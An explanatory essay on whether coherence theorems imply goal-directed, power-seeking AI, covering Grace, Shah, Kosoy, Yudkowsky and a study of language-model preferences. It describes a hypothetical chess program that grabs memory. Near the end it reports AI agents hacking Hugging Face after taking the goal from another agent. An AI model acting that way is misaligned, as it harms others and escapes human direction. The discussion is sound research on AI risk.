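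Her more realistic example is a digital assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that includes morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The customer now pays $1 a week more than for the original membership and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants the customer to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. It or its makers then have a reason to correct the weights.

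Grace thinks the correction will usually be small. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a single value, such as twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting the exact series of trades it has already made, or to lose interest in balls and adopt an unrelated goal. Since it no longer trades back and forth, it gets more of what it originally wanted. She infers that becoming more coherent generally makes an agent more goal-directed.

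This is a plausible account of agents that already want things in the world. But the correction could go the other way. The couple who disagree about the outing may decide to stay at home, and an assistant that keeps getting into trouble over gym memberships may stop making deals unless someone asks it to. Grace offers her claim as a guess and says she does not know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. She also doubts that the pressure applies directly to a machine with nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences could have a similar effect.

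AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similarly limited conclusion. Advanced systems need not satisfy the axioms or have goals, but a system that is at least minimally goal-directed will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed.

Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah's title originally used "imply" instead of "entail". A commenter suggested the change because "imply" can mean "make more likely" in everyday English, and Shah meant only that the conclusion doesn't follow logically.

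It is hard to tell whether a particular system is under the pressure Grace describes, because that depends on its internal workings. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that even the engineers who design current systems often can't understand how the systems think, except by reading the text they produce while reasoning.

### Whether goals were the premise all along

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post for LessWrong's retrospective on the writing of 2018. She agreed that the theorem does not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky, whose work Shah had linked to, ever thought it did. She read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it.

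Stephen Omohundro's classic paper *The Basic AI Drives* fits this reading. Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. He then argues that such a system will turn its goals into a utility function and protect that function from change. Shah quotes the definition to show that Omohundro assumed goals from the start and did not derive them from coherence.

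Kosoy added that the conditional claim is not very useful, since without further restrictions any behaviour maximizes something, and that researchers should therefore look for a better mathematical setting in which to study goals. She also rejected what she took to be Shah's larger proposal, that we should build AI without goals. In her view, protecting the world from dangerous machines would require complicated long-term plans, and making such plans is close to what "goal-directed" means. Shah replied that he no longer held so strong a view, if he ever had. He also thought that a system could plan without having a goal of its own, as Google Maps does when it plans a user's route home without trying to acquire anything for itself. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a map it was given, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and learn from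 it that resources are useful.

The same disagreement arises over chess programs. They play far better than any person, and nobody has seen one shut down other programs to get more computing power. One participant in the discussion suggested how this could happen by accident. A search that uses up a computer's memory can lead the operating system to close other programs, which frees memory for a deeper search that finds better moves. A chess program that learns from its results might then learn to use up memory. It would acquire resources without representing the other programs at all. If so, the details of the software matter at least as much as whether we say that the program has a goal.

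Formal arguments for resource-seeking also need a premise about the agent's utility function. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved one such result by assuming that extra resources allow the agent to reach a strictly higher utility. That assumption may hold for a chess program that gains more memory, but it fails for the twitching robot, whose utility is already as high as it can be.

In December 2019, a writer called Brangus proposed calling a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or one that models the entire universe, works out the effects of every possible movement and picks the one with the highest utility. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. The comparison is different for a strong chess program, because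 we can predict that it will win without being able to work out its moves.

This proposal explains well why nobody attributes goals to bottle caps. Shah objected that it makes having a goal depend on how much the observer knows. Many of his relatives find it easiest to think of their laptops as wanting things, but they would be wrong to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Brangus had also suggested using the shortest program that predicts the system, which does not depend on the observer's knowledge, but finding that program for a large AI system would be extremely hard. Shah still considered the proposal compatible with his own view, since it bases the worry about AI on goals and not on the axioms.

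### Training that grades results

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post that it seemed to miss how the argument worked. His example was a creature that pays a cent for each trade round a circle of apples, bananas and cherries. One can always claim that it wants a history with exactly those trades in it. But if a training process grades the creature by what it has at the end, every trip round the circle lowers its grade, so training will remove the habit and any preference for histories that contain it. He argued that natural selection has done the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

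One reply was that this supplies the premise Shah said was missing. The argument for danger needs two premises, that the agent cares about outcomes in the world and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power. "Outcomes" here means future results, which is narrower than what the theorem allows. Developers already train systems on long tasks and grade them by whether the final result is correct, and the commenter thought this was a perfectly good reason to accept the first premise. But that premise is a prediction about developers and doesn't follow from coherence.

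Another commenter replied that "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's point about training, and accused Shah's defenders of defining the term so narrowly that the arguments were easy to attack. The first commenter disagreed about how people had used the term.

The two commenters also argued about a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. The students don't care how much pretend money they finish with and trade only to make prices match numbers they find funny. The first commenter said the market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. The other replied that students who traded like this would soon run out of money, leaving consistent traders to set prices. The reply is right if running out of money stops students from trading and at least a few of them want to profit. Both conditions are facts about the classroom, so the example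 supports the view that the argument needs a premise about what the environment rewards.

Yudkowsky is right that Shah's construction does not protect a circular trader from training of this kind. But his argument depends mainly on the grades. If training rewards a system for getting certain results in many different situations, we should expect it to become good at getting those results, and that prediction does not require the axioms. Training also removes only what lowers the grade. A system could keep a preference about how it acts, such as a reluctance to deceive, if the preference never lowered its grade during training or if its trainers graded its conduct as well. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky himself treated it as a forecast rather than a theorem that any AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future will have undergone strong and general optimization, and he gave it a probability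 of 75 per cent.

### Preferences in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models' answers fit a utility function. The best-known study is *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked models which of two they preferred, accepting only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers, allowing for some random variation.

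Shah's construction does not make this test trivial, because the experimenters fixed the list of outcomes beforehand and the same outcome appears in many pairs. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a model could easily give answers that don't fit any assignment of utilities to the outcomes. If it answered by tossing a coin, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. Mazeika and colleagues found that circles became rarer as models became more capable, and that less than 1 per cent of sets of three formed a circle in the largest models. In those models, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its results.

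The two-answer format can make a model look more coherent than it is. Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses the action beginning with the letter "A". A language model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time once the experimenters averaged over both orders. It would appear indifferent between all outcomes, and a utility function that gives every outcome the same number would fit it perfectly. The largest models did have definite preferences on many pairs, so this can't explain the whole result, but it makes a low rate of circular preferences weak evidence by itself.

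*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines attempts to measure the cultural values of language models and criticizes forced choices. They found that models' answers varied considerably with how the questions were presented. They also re-examined comparisons between the lives of people from different countries, where Mazeika and colleagues had reported striking differences, and found that the results changed when a model could give a neutral answer. This bears on the completeness axiom because a test that permits only "A" or "B" can't distinguish a model that prefers A from one that would rather not choose.

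Someone can also give consistent answers about what she prefers without having a goal. She can rank all the teams in a football league by how much she would like them to win and never do anything to help one. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open-ended questions, and the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that their preferences carry over from one kind of question to another. Testing whether a model has a goal would require giving it the means to bring about an outcome, putting obstacles in its way and seeing whether it finds another way to do it.

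Even then, behaviour can be hard to interpret. Levine describes a delivery drone that puts a pizza down on a motorway because its map marks the place as the customer's address. We couldn't distinguish this drone by its behaviour alone from one with an accurate map and the aim of causing an accident. We could learn more by correcting the map and watching where the drone goes next.

Some AI systems clearly do pursue goals in this stronger sense. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yudkowsky cited the attack as a practical example of his argument about training. But according to Levine, the agents had adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, and no human had given it to them. The attack is therefore much better evidence that current systems can work towards a result than that each has a fixed utility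 function of its own.
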